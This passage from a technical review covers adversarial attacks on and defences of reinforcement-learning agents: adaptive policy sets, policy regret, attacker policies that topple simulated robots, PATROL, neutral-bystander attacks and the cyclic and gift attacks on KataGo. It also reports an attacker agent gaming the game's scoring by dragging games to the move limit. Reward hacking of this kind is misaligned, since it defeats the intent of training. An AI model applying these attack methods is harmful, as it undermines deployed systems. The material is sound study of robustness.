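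Returns under PA-AD rose on all four robots as the set grew from three policies to five and then seven. Even three policies beat the older defences. Enlarging the set improves the best policy available to EXP3 but weakens the algorithm's guarantee, because it has more policies to try.

The new policies and the adaptation both seem to matter, by amounts that vary by robot. Liu and colleagues applied the same EXP3 rule to a set of three older defences. Under PA-AD, this set earned 3,158 on Walker2d, far below PROTECTED's 5,803, but 4,328 on HalfCheetah, almost as much as PROTECTED. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) reports that PROTECTED with adaptation turned off earned 3,103 on Ant and 2,331 on HalfCheetah under PA-AD, compared with 4,312 and 4,411 with adaptation. The comparison is rough because the figures with adaptation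 exactly match those in the original PROTECTED paper, so the two sets of figures may come from different attackers.

PROTECTED also trains more reliably. Liu and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method and reported the median. The best WocaR agent earned 4,273 on Ant under PA-AD, close to PROTECTED's median. They suggest that older methods often get stuck at a poor policy, and that searching for one that behaves differently helps training get out. This fits Li and colleagues' account of why max–min training gives disappointing results.

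### Attacks on a timetable

Liu and colleagues ran the switching tests in the Ant environment, alternating between PA-AD and no attack. In the periodic tests, the period ranged from 100 to 1,000 episodes, and one test alternated between 500 and 1,000. In the random tests, the attack could switch on or off every 50 episodes, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

PROTECTED had a higher running average than two older defences throughout, and in the random tests its lead grew as switching became more frequent. Liu and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of returns. The weights shifted noticeably within each period, and more erratically when the switching was random.

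It isn't clear how much of PROTECTED's lead came from tracking the attacks. On Ant, it beat WocaR by 173 points without an attack and by 1,148 under PA-AD, so it could win a mixture of the two even if it tracked the changes badly. Comparing it with the best single policy from its own set would show how much the tracking helped.

EXP3 can be slow to respond to a change, because its weights depend on the total of all past returns. After 1,000 episodes without attacks, Fast leads Cautious by about 1,000,000 points. When attacks begin, Cautious gains 2,000 points on Fast per episode, so it needs about 500 episodes to catch up. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) describes a similar weakness in rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays one move 60 per cent of the time, EXP3 settles on the move that beats that one, and loses heavily if the opponent suddenly changes strategy.

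### When the attacker reacts

It makes sense to ask what Cautious would have earned under the same attacks if the attacks follow a timetable, but not if the attacker reacts to the agent, because a different policy would then have faced different attacks.

Suppose the attacker attacks in every episode that follows a use of Fast, and in no others. An agent that picks Fast at random in a third of episodes is then attacked in a third of episodes and averages 4,333 points. Always using Fast or always using Cautious would average the same against that fixed sequence of attacks, so the agent's average regret is zero. But if the agent had always used Cautious, the attacker would have stayed away and the agent would have earned 5,000 points per episode. Regret as defined above doesn't include this loss of 667 points per episode.

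Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to count this loss. In terms of return, it is

$$\text{PolicyRegret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi,\nu_t^{\pi})-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\big]$$

where $\nu_t^{\pi}$ is what the attacker would have done in episode $t$ if the agent had used $\pi$ from the start.

The two measures can conflict. Always using Cautious gives no policy regret in this example, but it gives an ordinary regret of 1,000 per episode, because Fast would have earned 6,000 with no attack. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some settings any strategy that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The conflict goes away if both sides use stable low-regret learning rules, but an attacker doesn't have to use one.

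EXP3's guarantee still means that, over many episodes, even a reacting attacker can't hold the agent's average return far below what its best policy would earn under constant attack, which is 3,000 in the example. But the reacting attacker does more damage per attack. Compared with Fast's return in quiet conditions, each of its attacks lowers the return by 5,000 points, while each attack by a constant attacker lowers it by 3,000. This matters if attacks use up resources or risk detection. The attacker's and agent's interests are then no longer directly opposed, and *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in some such games a player who anticipates the learner's rule can gain more than by committing to a strategy in advance.

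Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an opponent built to defeat EXP3. It copies the algorithm's calculations and sets the loss from each option equal to that option's current probability, so the options the agent favours bring the largest losses. The probabilities gradually even out, and with five options the agent ends up losing about a fifth of the maximum in every round. If the agent had stuck to one option, the copied calculations would have steadily lowered that option's probability and therefore its loss. An attacker limited to small changes in a robot's observations can't set returns this freely, so the construction doesn't prove that PROTECTED would fail, but such an attacker could aim for a similar effect.

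### What theory allows

Robots move through a sequence of states, which rounds of a simple game leave out. A Markov game includes them: the actions of two players together determine the next state. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, work out how policy regret depends on what the opponent can do:

- If the opponent remembers everything, no learner can stop policy regret from growing in proportion to the number of episodes in the worst case. The opponent can punish a bad first choice for ever.
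- If the opponent has no memory but can change its behaviour arbitrarily between episodes, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.
- If the opponent has a short memory and a fixed rule for responding, the learner may still have to try every policy. With 10 states, 10 steps and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies.
- If the opponent is also consistent, policy regret can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$. With 100 times as many episodes, regret per episode falls to a tenth.

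Consistency means that if two policies act alike in a given state at a given step, the opponent responds alike there. The learner can then apply what it learns about one policy to others. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that this is natural for a self-interested opponent, as distinct from a simply malicious one, which a defender may well face. Their algorithms need few episodes but a great deal of computation, because they have to search an exponentially large set of policies.

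*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ result to learners who see only part of the state. The opponent must have limited memory, and its response must change only slightly when the learner's policy changes slightly. The learner keeps each policy for a long stretch because, after each change, it must wait until the opponent no longer remembers the old policy. It ends a stretch early if the data contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Arora also proves that regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ even against an opponent who never reacts. These proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they don't directly cover the simulated robots.

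Arora, Dekel and Tewari offer a simpler remedy for a small set of policies like PROTECTED's. The agent keeps each policy it chooses for a block of episodes longer than the attacker's memory, then updates its weights once, using the block's average. Policy regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$, which is faster than $\sqrt T$, but regret per episode still falls towards zero. PROTECTED draws a new policy before every episode, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

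### The adaptation rule remains untested

Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the set of policies and that the agent will adapt. This attacker looks for the attack that leaves even the best choice from the set with a low return. But it uses the same attack in every episode, so it can't wait for the weights to settle on Fast before striking. In the switching tests, the timing of the attacks changed but didn't depend on the agent's choices. No attacker learned when to strike from the weights or from the policies the agent had used.

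Belaire and colleagues' main experiments don't fill this gap, because the attackers in them interfere with observations and don't try to manipulate the choice of policy between episodes. Belaire and colleagues object to PROTECTED's 800 episodes of adaptation because a self-driving car can't wait until after a crash to adapt. Their defence, A3B, trains a single policy to allow for the true states that an attacker is most likely to be hiding. Under PA-AD, A3B earned 3,205 on Ant, slightly more than PROTECTED without adaptation but well below the 4,312 that PROTECTED earned with it.

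The closest experimental evidence comes from *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which studies a different threat model. Its agents learn during deployment while an attacker falsifies their rewards. In simple repeated-choice tasks, attackers who adapted raised regret much more than attackers who didn't, although the paper's defence kept regret low against both. PROTECTED also relies on accurate rewards, because it chooses policies by the returns it observes. In the robot tests, the attacker could falsify the policies' observations but not the returns. A deployed robot would need sensors to measure its return, and an attacker who tampered with those sensors could steer the choice of policy without changing the policies' observations.

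## Opponents trained to exploit a fixed agent

An attacker who controls another player can change what the victim observes just by moving. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced this attack and used it to beat simulated robots that had trained against strong opponents. Many of the attackers won by lying on the ground in positions that made the victim fall over. Training the victim against one of these attackers stopped that attacker, but a new one trained in the same way won at least as often as the first had.

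### Freezing the victim

In a two-player contest, the next state depends on both players' actions. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the opponent takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, its actions can be averaged out:

$$T_v(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

For robots, whose actions are continuous, the sum becomes an integral. The result depends only on the opponent's action, so the victim becomes part of the environment's dynamics. Suppose a goalkeeper dives left 70 per cent of the time when the ball is in a certain position. For a kicker who always faces this goalkeeper, the habit is a fixed part of the environment, like a slope in the pitch, and the kicker can learn by trial and error to shoot right. The attacker therefore has an ordinary single-agent problem, like the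 attackers that learned to alter observations.

The attacker has to play many games against the victim but never sees its weights. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with PPO and rewarded them only at the end of each game, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the 680 million or more used to train each victim. They consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

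The reduction is less straightforward if the victim has a memory, as it did in three of the four contests, because the memory is then part of the state and the attacker can't observe it. The attack still worked against some of these victims.

### Winning without standing up

The victims came from an earlier project, which had trained them by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies or older versions of each other. There were four contests:

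- You Shall Not Pass. A humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a line.
- Kick and Defend. Two humanoids play a penalty shootout.
- Sumo Humans. Two humanoids fight in a ring, and a player wins by staying up after the other falls.
- Sumo Ants. Two four-legged robots play the same game.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86 per cent of games without ever standing up, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The attackers in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground and did better than normal opponents against most victims.

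In Sumo Humans, an attacker that falls loses immediately, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker has more room to confuse a victim when more of the victim's inputs describe the attacker's body. There are 24 such inputs for a humanoid and 15 for an ant, but a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

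Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the attackers' wins. A limp robot and a robot that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests. But they won 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, so strange behaviour may account for part of the attackers' success there.

Gleave and colleagues also tested how the attack works by "masking" the runner in You Shall Not Pass, replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent, but against the attacker, the masked runner won 99 per cent of games. The attacker hardly obstructed the runner, and its success depended on the runner seeing it.

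### One opponent, or the procedure that produces them

The obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner, training one version against the attacker alone and another against a random mixture of the attacker and a normal blocker. Both versions cut the attacker's win rate to around 10 per cent. The runner trained against the attacker alone lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The runner trained on the mixture kept most of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate against it rose to 57 per cent.

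They then froze each hardened runner and trained a new attacker against it. The new attackers won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying in the runner's way and tripping it, whereas the original had made the runner fall without touching it.

Let $A(\pi)$ be the opponent that the attack procedure produces when its target is the policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the hardened version of $\pi$. The hardened runner did well against $A(\pi)$ and badly against $A(\pi')$. A defender who tested it only against $A(\pi)$ would have reported that the defence had nearly solved the problem. However, $A(\pi')$ is the opponent that a real attacker would train after the defender released the hardened runner.

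Gleave and colleagues see the change of tactics as some progress, since the defence seems to have blocked attacks that rely on confusion. But the new attackers also beat the original runner, so the runner could already be tripped before the defence, and the first attackers had learned to exploit a different weakness.

Some later work left out the second measurement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, developed a stronger attack and reported that agents retrained against it became more resistant. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that the study did not mount a new attack on the retrained agents. This omission matters outside robot contests too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a defence stopped one attacker completely but lost to the next attacker.

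*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) defines a victim's exploitability by its return against the worst possible opponent, so a victim counts as robust only if no opponent can exploit it. A newly trained attacker, like any other attack, gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Looking for an equilibrium

Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining may not help either. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The victim wins if the sides match, and the attacker wins if they differ. If the victim always shows heads, the attacker learns to show tails. Retraining teaches the victim to show tails, so the next attacker learns to show heads, and the victim is then retrained to show heads again. Each retrained victim beats the previous attacker but is no safer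 against a new one than the original victim was.

A victim that chooses heads or tails at random wins half its games against every opponent, including ones it has never met. If both players do this, they are at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. With $V$ as the first player's expected return, an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ of a zero-sum game satisfies

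$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality provides the defence. Whatever policy $\pi_2$ an attacker trains, the first player's return is at least $V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$.

PATROL searches for such a pair by keeping a small population of policies for each side, two per side in the main experiments. In each round, every policy trains against the opposing policy that currently does best against it. Guo and colleagues then trained fresh attackers against the finished agents in the four robot contests, a version of Pong, and the strategy game StarCraft II. They used Gleave and colleagues' attack and a stronger one that also rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. The attackers generally won less often against PATROL agents than against self-play agents, although the difference was hard to discern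 in Sumo Ants. PATROL took 41.5 hours to train on You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 for self-play.

The equilibrium guarantee doesn't establish how well an agent will do in the worst case. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's policy for one side won only 24 per cent of games against its policy for the other, so even a perfect guarantee might ensure only a low win rate for that side. The proof also assumes a population large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent, and two policies per side are unlikely to meet that condition. The evidence for the trained agents is therefore mainly experimental.

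In those experiments, the fresh attackers won less often on average than the opponent that PATROL had trained alongside the victim. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, which predicts that no attacker will do better than that opponent. But it also means that the attack procedure failed to find an opponent as strong as one that already existed. Starting some attackers from that opponent's policy would have made the test harder.

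### Attackers that are only bystanders

The attackers so far have been the victim's direct opponents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers that neither compete nor cooperate with the victim, such as another car on the same road. The experiments used small StarCraft II battles and driving tasks in Highway-env. In the battles, the victims fought units run by the game's built-in program, and the attackers controlled neutral units that couldn't directly harm the victims' army.

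The same reduction applies, with every agent except the attackers held fixed. The attackers' reward is harder to define. In a zero-sum contest, an attacker can be rewarded for its own result, but an attacker that is only a bystander has none, and the victim's reward may be private. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded progress along "failure paths", mainly damage to the victim and delay to its task, and chose a weight for each by hand.

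Calculating this reward at every step would require a view of the whole map. Instead, a second network $M$ with a memory estimates it from the attackers' partial observations $o_t$. Training minimises

$$\Big(R_{\text{end}}-\sum_{t=1}^{l}M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

over an episode of $l$ steps, where $R_{\text{end}}$ is zero if the victim completes its task and large if it fails. A single episode doesn't reveal which steps deserve the credit, but over many episodes the network can learn which observations tend to come before a failure. On one map, attackers trained in 2 million episodes with these estimates, compared with 18 million with an older type of reward.

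The table gives the victims' win rates in per cent. A "win" in the driving tasks means completing the drive.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | None | 100 | 4 |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | None | 100 | 10 |
| Eight marines against eight | None | 95 | 8 |
| Mixed squads of ten | None | 96 | 0 |
| Highway, three victim cars | None | 100 | 12 |
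| Intersection, one victim car | None | 72 | 28 |
| Intersection, one victim car | CAMP | 82 | 44 |
| One marine against one | CAMP | 100 | 6 |
| One marine against one | PATROL | 98 | 82 |
| One marine against one | PATROL, attackers retrained and their number changed | 98 | 38 |

Peng and colleagues summarise the undefended results as a fall from at least 95 per cent to at most 10 per cent on every task, but this is true only of the four battles, not the two driving tasks. The attack is still very effective. The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so the mere presence of bystanders wasn't new to them.

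It is less clear how the bystanders win. Each driving task put three attacking cars on the road, which could block or hit the victim without confusing it. A masking test like Gleave and colleagues' could separate the effect of confusion from that of blocking or collisions, but the paper's five research questions don't include one.

### Checking the defences against the tables

Peng and colleagues conclude that existing defences can't cope with their attack. The evidence differs a good deal between the defences.

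Peng and colleagues first retrained a team of StarCraft victims against three fixed attackers. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80 per cent, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95 to 35 per cent. (The text and the table's caption name different maps for this experiment.) The researchers count the retraining as a failure because it didn't settle and ordinary play suffered, although the victims did learn to beat those three attackers. Like the runner that trained against a single attacker, the victims lost much of their ordinary skill. The table has no result against new attackers.

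*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAMP, which adds random noise to the agent's observations during training and is designed to maximise the certified radius, the largest change to the observations that its performance guarantee covers. A neutral marine that walks across the map changes the actual state of the game, which the guarantee does not cover. CAMP made almost no difference in the marine battle. At the intersection, the victim completed 44 per cent of drives under attack with CAMP, rather than 28 without it, but it also did ten percentage points better when there was no attack, so much of the gain may come from better driving in general.

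PATROL is the most interesting case. Peng and colleagues argue that it works when there is one victim and one attacker known to the defender, and that it collapses against retrained attackers in different numbers. The table does show a fall from 82 to 38 per cent. However, two things changed at once, since the attackers in the last row were both retrained and present in a different number. Four combinations would be needed to separate the causes:

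| | Original number | Changed number |
|---|---|---|
| Original attackers | 82 | Not reported |
| Retrained attackers | Not reported | 38 |

Either change could be responsible. Peng and colleagues found in the same study that attackers working in groups did more damage than a single attacker, so the number of attackers is a plausible cause. Retraining is also plausible, given what happened to the hardened runners. The PATROL results come from only one map, the simplest of the battles. The 38 per cent is still far above the undefended victim's 4 per cent, although the undefended victim didn't face the changed number of attackers.

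Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender knows nothing about the attack in advance, and they tested PATROL against attackers trained after the defence was finished, so it is wrong to describe PATROL as a defence against a known attacker. Peng and colleagues are right, however, that its guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. Guo and colleagues leave games with more players to future work. A battle between two marines with a neutral unit nearby has three parties, so the guarantee doesn't apply to either PATROL row.

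There is thus decent evidence that PATROL is robust to one procedure, training a single direct opponent. Training a team of bystanders involves a different threat model, so a good result against a single opponent is only weak evidence that PATROL would withstand it.

### Training against a population

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues proposed training the victim against a growing pool of opponents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in which the adversaries disturb a single agent's actions. In each episode, the agent faces a randomly chosen adversary. If it adapts too closely to one, another can exploit the resulting weakness. The adversaries differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different random samples.

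Czempin and Gleave tested the idea by training a victim against $n$ opponents, alternating between updates to the victim and updates to the opponents. They then froze the victim and ran Gleave and colleagues' attack on it with new attackers. They used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out.

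Victims trained through self-play were vulnerable in both games, but in Simple Push the attack succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore these symbols. Attackers learned to use them against the victim when there were 50 or more possible symbols, but failed when there were fewer than 25.

Population training helped in both games. In Laser Tag, attackers overtook the average self-play victim after fewer than 15 million steps, but needed almost twice as long against a victim trained with 80 opponents. The victims had trained for 25 million steps. In Simple Push, two opponents were enough to make the victim significantly harder to exploit, and adding more made no clear difference. Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents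 needed depends on how many such strategies a game allows.

The protection weakened as the attackers kept training. Over 50 million steps, attackers in Laser Tag came to beat the population-trained victims on average. In Simple Push, they were narrowly ahead by the end. The time an attacker takes to find a winning policy is a more useful measure than its return at the end of training, because an attacker can save its best version and stop there. In Laser Tag, the attackers' average return against self-play victims fell after 20 million steps, so a comparison at the end of training would make self-play look like the better defence.

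The amount of training required is a bigger objection. Every opponent trains for as many steps as the victim, so the total is $n+1$ times that of the victim alone. With 80 opponents and 25 million steps each, it comes to about 2 billion steps, and this raises the training an attacker needs from under 15 million steps to under 30 million. Czempin and Gleave reply that a defender can often limit how many games an attacker plays against the victim, for example by restricting online access, and that many attackers have little computing power. That is a reasonable defence of the method when the victim stays on the defender's servers, but not once an attacker has a copy of the victim to practise against.

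Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation. They train one attacker and one victim together but have the attacker learn much faster, so the victim always faces something close to its current worst opponent. They prove that this method converges to the most robust policy under their assumptions. In a small poker game and a robot sumo contest, it produced less exploitable victims than self-play or ordinary adversarial training. Like PATROL, it prepares the victim for the worst opponent within a specified game, so the defender still has to decide who the players are and what they can do.

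## Three defences of a superhuman Go program

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human, but a simple attack beats it too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each. Every defence did well against the original attacker but lost to a new one.

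A Go program should be easy to defend. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the program doesn't have to give up ordinary skill to be robust, since perfect play would beat every opponent. The defenders also knew which weakness to fix.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

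KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then explores promising moves, likely replies and later moves, and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Researchers measure search in visits, and more visits make the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for KataGo's December 2023 network to rate higher than every human player in history. KataGo trains by playing itself, and the network learns to predict both the moves the search favours and the winner.

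In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that ring from the outside. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. An amateur would capture the small group first, which removes the danger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, an attacker that played this way won 97 per cent of games against an undefended 2022 network with 4,096 visits, and still won 72 per cent when the network had ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs.

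### An attacker that predicts the victim's replies

The attackers have grey-box access, which means they can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output but can't see the weights or compute gradients through them. As in the robot contests, they train against a frozen victim.

An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, so it assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as it does. The attacker's search instead uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, so it can find plans that work only if the victim blunders. An ordinary search would reject these plans because it would predict a good reply. The attacker's predictions are imperfect because they use only the victim's network, while the victim also searches before it moves.

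In the tests, every attacker used 600 visits per move, about half of which ran the victim's network. The attacker's own network has a million parameters, compared with at least 26 million for the victims. Training begins against a victim with few visits. Each time the attacker's win rate passes a threshold, usually 75 per cent, the victim gets more visits, typically twice as many.

### Three definitions of robustness

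Go has no natural counterpart to the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, so Tseng and colleagues propose three other definitions of robustness:

- Human robustness. The program never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. To make this precise, they imagine an all-knowing observer who hands some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.
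- Training-compute robustness. It takes a lot of computation to train an attacker that beats the program.
- Inference-compute robustness. The program's results against an attacker improve quickly when it has more time to search.

Training-compute robustness can be written as

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\Big\{\text{compute to train }\pi_{\text{adv}}\;:\;\Pr\big[\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi\big]\ge 1-p\Big\}$$

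where the attacker $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ may use no more compute per move than the victim $\pi$. With $p=0.2$, for example, it is the cost of the cheapest attacker that wins at least 80 per cent of games. Dividing by the victim's own training compute gives a percentage. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on $C_p$, because somebody may later find a cheaper one.

$C_{0.5}$ also depends on the threat model. It is zero if the attacker has the victim's weights, because the attacker can copy them and win half the games without any training. A 50 per cent win rate therefore means little by itself, but it matters here because the attackers win with strategies that a decent human player could easily beat.

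Measuring inference-compute robustness requires a baseline, because extra search helps against any opponent. Tseng and colleagues measure how much extra search a victim needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more extra search than that to beat an attacker, it lacks inference-compute robustness.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022 KataGo's creator, David Wu, set 0.08 per cent of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more dangerous shapes. The defended program never lost to the original attacker.

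An attacker that continued training against the defended networks won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27 per cent at 65,536. It still used a cyclic attack, but it built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had blocked many other versions of the attack.

They also trained an attacker from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, hoping it would find something different. It found the gift attack, in which the victim needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. The victim would normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker has arranged the board so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life. The victim makes this mistake even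 though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule.

The gift attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, and its training took 6 per cent of the victim's compute. Its win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits, because the damage comes only a few moves after the gift and a longer search can find it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come far earlier than the capture.

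Partway through training, the gift attacker started dragging games out to the 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board as it stood. At one point 59 per cent of its training games ended this way. Exploiting the scoring does not test the victim, so Tseng and colleagues fixed the problem by counting these games as losses and then penalising them more heavily than ordinary losses.

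In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which lured the victim into a larger, oblong ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save compute.

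People can use some of these attacks without access to the network. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the recorded games and then played without computer help. Using the large ring, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the earlier cyclic attacker at 512 visits. The gift attack worked against a victim with one visit but not with 256 or more.

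### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had to wait for somebody to find each new attack. Iterated adversarial training alternates between finding attacks and training against them. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 network, $v_0$, and the original cyclic attacker, $a_0$. In round $n$, they trained the victim $v_n$ to beat $a_{n-1}$, then trained a new attacker $a_n$ to beat $v_n$. The victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. They repeated this for nine rounds.

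Their main results come from a table of attackers' win rates, with a row for each victim and a column for each attacker. The idealised version below shows the expected pattern for the first few rounds.

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | High | High | High | High |
| $v_1$ | Low | High | High | High |
| $v_2$ | Low | Low | High | High |
| $v_3$ | Low | Low | Low | High |

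The diagonal, from $v_0$ against $a_0$ to $v_3$ against $a_3$, shows each victim against the attacker trained to beat it. The cells just below the diagonal show victims against the attackers they had trained to beat. If testers looked only at cells below the diagonal, every victim would seem robust.

The cells further from the diagonal show whether the process is cycling, as it did in matching pennies. Here the victims still resisted earlier attackers when they had at least 16 visits, probably in part because their training data included games from every previous round. The attackers also still beat earlier victims.

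The real table departs from this pattern in rounds 5, 6 and 8, where the attackers did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Those three victims were probably still vulnerable, because $a_9$ beats every victim, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck during training.

The final victim, $v_9$, beat all attackers from $a_0$ to $a_8$. But $a_9$ won 59 per cent of games against it when $v_9$ used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536, although $a_9$ had trained against at most 512 visits. All the training that led to $a_9$ took 26 per cent as much compute as the training that led to $v_9$.

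A real attacker wouldn't have $v_1$ to $v_8$ to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers separately from the nine rounds. One, the "atari" attacker, leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning open to immediate capture. It threatens a weak link in the victim's ring, and the victim defends the link when it should be capturing stones. With under 5 per cent of $v_9$'s compute, this attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

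The other separately trained attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It begins by passing its turn several times. When it plays black, the victim could win immediately by passing too, but a KataGo setting prevents that. With the setting off, the attacker's strategy no longer works when it plays black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different cyclic attack.

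The attackers were searching slightly more than the victim did at 512 visits, but the gift attacker and these two did not need that advantage to win. With just 64 visits, they still won between 55 and 91 per cent of games.

Defending took much less computation than attacking. The nine rounds of victim training used the equivalent of 282 days on a single Nvidia V100 processor, while the attackers used 5,114. Training against the attackers also made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play, as the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against $v_9$ when both had 4,096 visits.

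### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can relate any patch to any other.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely through self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits and better than them with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

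The original attacker had never played a vision transformer, yet it won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The further-trained attacker also did well against a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so its success didn't depend only on a weakness specific to transformers.

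A hand-made position on an 11-by-11 board gives more direct evidence that the ring causes the mistake. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave white a 79.9 per cent chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits was enough for the transformer to evaluate the original position correctly.

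The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and did not shrink as the model's play improved. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, though they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a larger benefit from a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, what they call attack probability fell from 70.44 per cent for a convolutional network to 23.91 per cent for the hybrid. This is a static test, and KataGo's defended networks also did well against the original attacker before losing to new ones. The result does suggest that the type of network affects how often the mistake occurs, even if changing it doesn't remove the weakness.

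### Harder to attack, but by how much?

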